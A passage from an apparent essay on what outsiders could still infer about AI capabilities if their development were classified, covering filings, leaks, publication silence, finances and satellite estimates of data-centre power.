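| Markets and filings | Classified facts, which securities rules keep out of filings | Total revenue and spending |
| Disclosure laws | Details for state and European regulators without clearances | General safety frameworks |
| Leaks | Most disclosures, because of the threat of prison | Rumours, and reports to cleared officials |
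| Chips and electricity | The division of chips between uses | Buildings, cooling equipment and power demand |

Silence might become more informative for a while. If a company that had published perplexity figures every few months suddenly stopped, outsiders would have reason to suspect classification, as Flerov did when papers on fission stopped appearing.

Financial totals would be harder to suppress, because a company with public shareholders can't conceal tens of billions of dollars of spending. A jump in revenue from unnamed government customers would be at most a weak clue to capability, since a large contract can pay for an ordinary model.

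Electricity use would be the hardest thing to hide. The US government could put data centres on federal land, keep their permits out of public files and restrict imaging by the satellite companies it licenses, but it couldn't restrict imaging by foreign companies. Outsiders could probably still estimate a large site's power to within a factor of about 1.4 and see which companies owned the biggest sites. But as with the Soviet enrichment plants, they wouldn't know how much anyone was producing with that power.
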